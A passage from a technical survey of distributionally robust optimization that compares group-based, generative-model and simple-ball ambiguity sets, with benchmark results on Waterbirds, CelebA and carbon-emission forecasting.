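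Group DRO's large gains on Waterbirds don't contradict these results, because Waterbirds deliberately shifts the proportions of four labelled groups, which is exactly the kind of shift Group DRO assumes. The shift from California to Puerto Rico was not designed to fit any neighbourhood.

### Neighbourhoods built from groups

Group DRO assumes that each group stays the same inside, which is doubtful for a group with only a few examples. Two teams have therefore put a Wasserstein ball around each group. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, use order-1 balls, and Jo and colleagues use infinite-order ones. Both allow any mixture of the resulting distributions:

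Σ over groups g of β_g · Q_g, where Q_g lies within ε_g of the past distribution of group g.

The weights β_g can be any proportions that add up to 1, so the radius only has to cover changes within groups, however much the mix of groups changes. Each round of training alters each example to increase its loss, gives more weight to groups with high losses, and then updates the model.

Jo and colleagues measure distance using the features that the network computes just before its final layer, where similar birds should be close together even if their pixels differ. This reduces the problem with backgrounds, but some points in feature space may not correspond to any possible photograph. The features also change during training, so a fixed radius can allow different changes at different stages.

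When only the group proportions changed, the extra balls added little. Worst-group accuracy was 90.8% on Waterbirds, against 90.6% for Group DRO, and 90.4% against 89.3% on CelebA, a set of face photographs. The gains were larger when the data within a rare group changed. In an experiment with coloured digits, the rare group's images were upright in training but rotated by 90 degrees in testing. Accuracy was 71.8% with the extra balls and 65.9% with Group DRO, though Group DRO's result varied widely over three runs.

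These methods need to know which group each training example belongs to. Kim and colleagues instead infer groups by clustering TabPFN's internal representations of the data. TabPFN predicts through a weighted vote of past cases. In their simulation, when the test case came from a small group, only 23% of the weight went to past cases from the same group. Training 0.016% of the model's parameters with Group DRO raised this to 56%. On five tabular benchmarks, the trained model's accuracy on the worst group was, on average, substantially higher than the original model's.

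Another version of their method allows for outcome shifts. It makes separate predictions from several subsets of the past data and assumes the future relation between inputs and outcomes is a mixture of those predictions. This could cover a move to a place that resembles part of the old data, but not a relation that appears nowhere in it.

### Neighbourhoods made by generative models

A generative model learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data, so it can help exclude implausible futures. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025) defines a neighbourhood as all the distributions that a diffusion model can produce while its training loss on the past data stays below a limit. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) extends the idea to other generative models. During training,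 one step adjusts the generator to produce examples that the predictor handles badly, and the next trains the predictor on them.

The limit on the generator's loss bounds D(P‖Q), the KL divergence in the opposite direction. Under this bound, the future distribution must cover past cases but can also include new ones. In the pretzel example, D(Q‖P) is infinite, while D(P‖Q) is ln(1/0.97), or about 0.03.

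Wen and Yang tested the method on forecasts of carbon emissions from electricity generation. They trained the models on data from California for 2023 and 2024 and tested them on 14 datasets from other years or from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom.

| Method | Average squared error | Error on the worst dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| DRO with a Wasserstein ball | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
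| DRO with a KL ball | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Plain training with extra generated data | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| DRO with a generative neighbourhood | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

The generative neighbourhood did best on all 14 datasets. Adding generated data without any worst-case training beat both simple balls on average, so much of the gain may come from the generator. The two papers report identical figures for the diffusion version, so they should count as one experiment. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that papers on new robust methods typically use few baselines and differ in their datasets and training procedures.

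The same experiment shows that Wasserstein distance may be a poor guide to how difficult a shift is. The Queensland data for 2021 were further from the training data than those for 2023 (0.305 against 0.203), but every method had a lower error on the 2021 data. With the generative neighbourhood, the error was 0.0186 in 2021 and 0.0509 in 2023.

A generative neighbourhood is also limited by its generator. The real worst case may lie some Wasserstein distance Γ from the nearest distribution the generator can produce, and nobody knows Γ in advance. The method may then underestimate the worst-case loss by up to Γ times the loss's Lipschitz constant, in addition to its other errors.

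### The case for simple balls

A simple ball needs no list of possible shifts. Suppose a school opens near the cake shop, and pupils who would pay at most $5 replace a fifth of the customers. A seller who allowed only for a new mix of locals and tourists expected at least $20 per customer and now earns $16. The chi-squared ball fails too, because no past customer had a limit of $5. The TV ball's guarantee of $14 and the Wasserstein ball's guarantee of about $4 still hold.

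A simple ball around the past distribution doesn't require samples from the future, whereas many methods of adapting a model do. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* recommends distributionally robust optimization (DRO) for this reason, using the example of a firm that must predict which customers will leave in a coming period before it has data from that period.

Their guarantees can also hold whatever causes the shift. For instance, the third section's bound on SAA's regret under a Wasserstein radius applies whether the distance comes from a new mix of groups, a changed relation or a new category. Li and colleagues give an example in which the regret grows in proportion to the distance, so no general bound can grow more slowly.

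This advantage is smaller for neural networks. Exact methods for Wasserstein DRO usually require convex losses, so developers have to approximate the worst case by altering training examples step by step. The methods based on groups and generative models use similar approximations. Wen and Yang prove only that their method approaches a predictor that small changes would barely improve, which may not be the best one.
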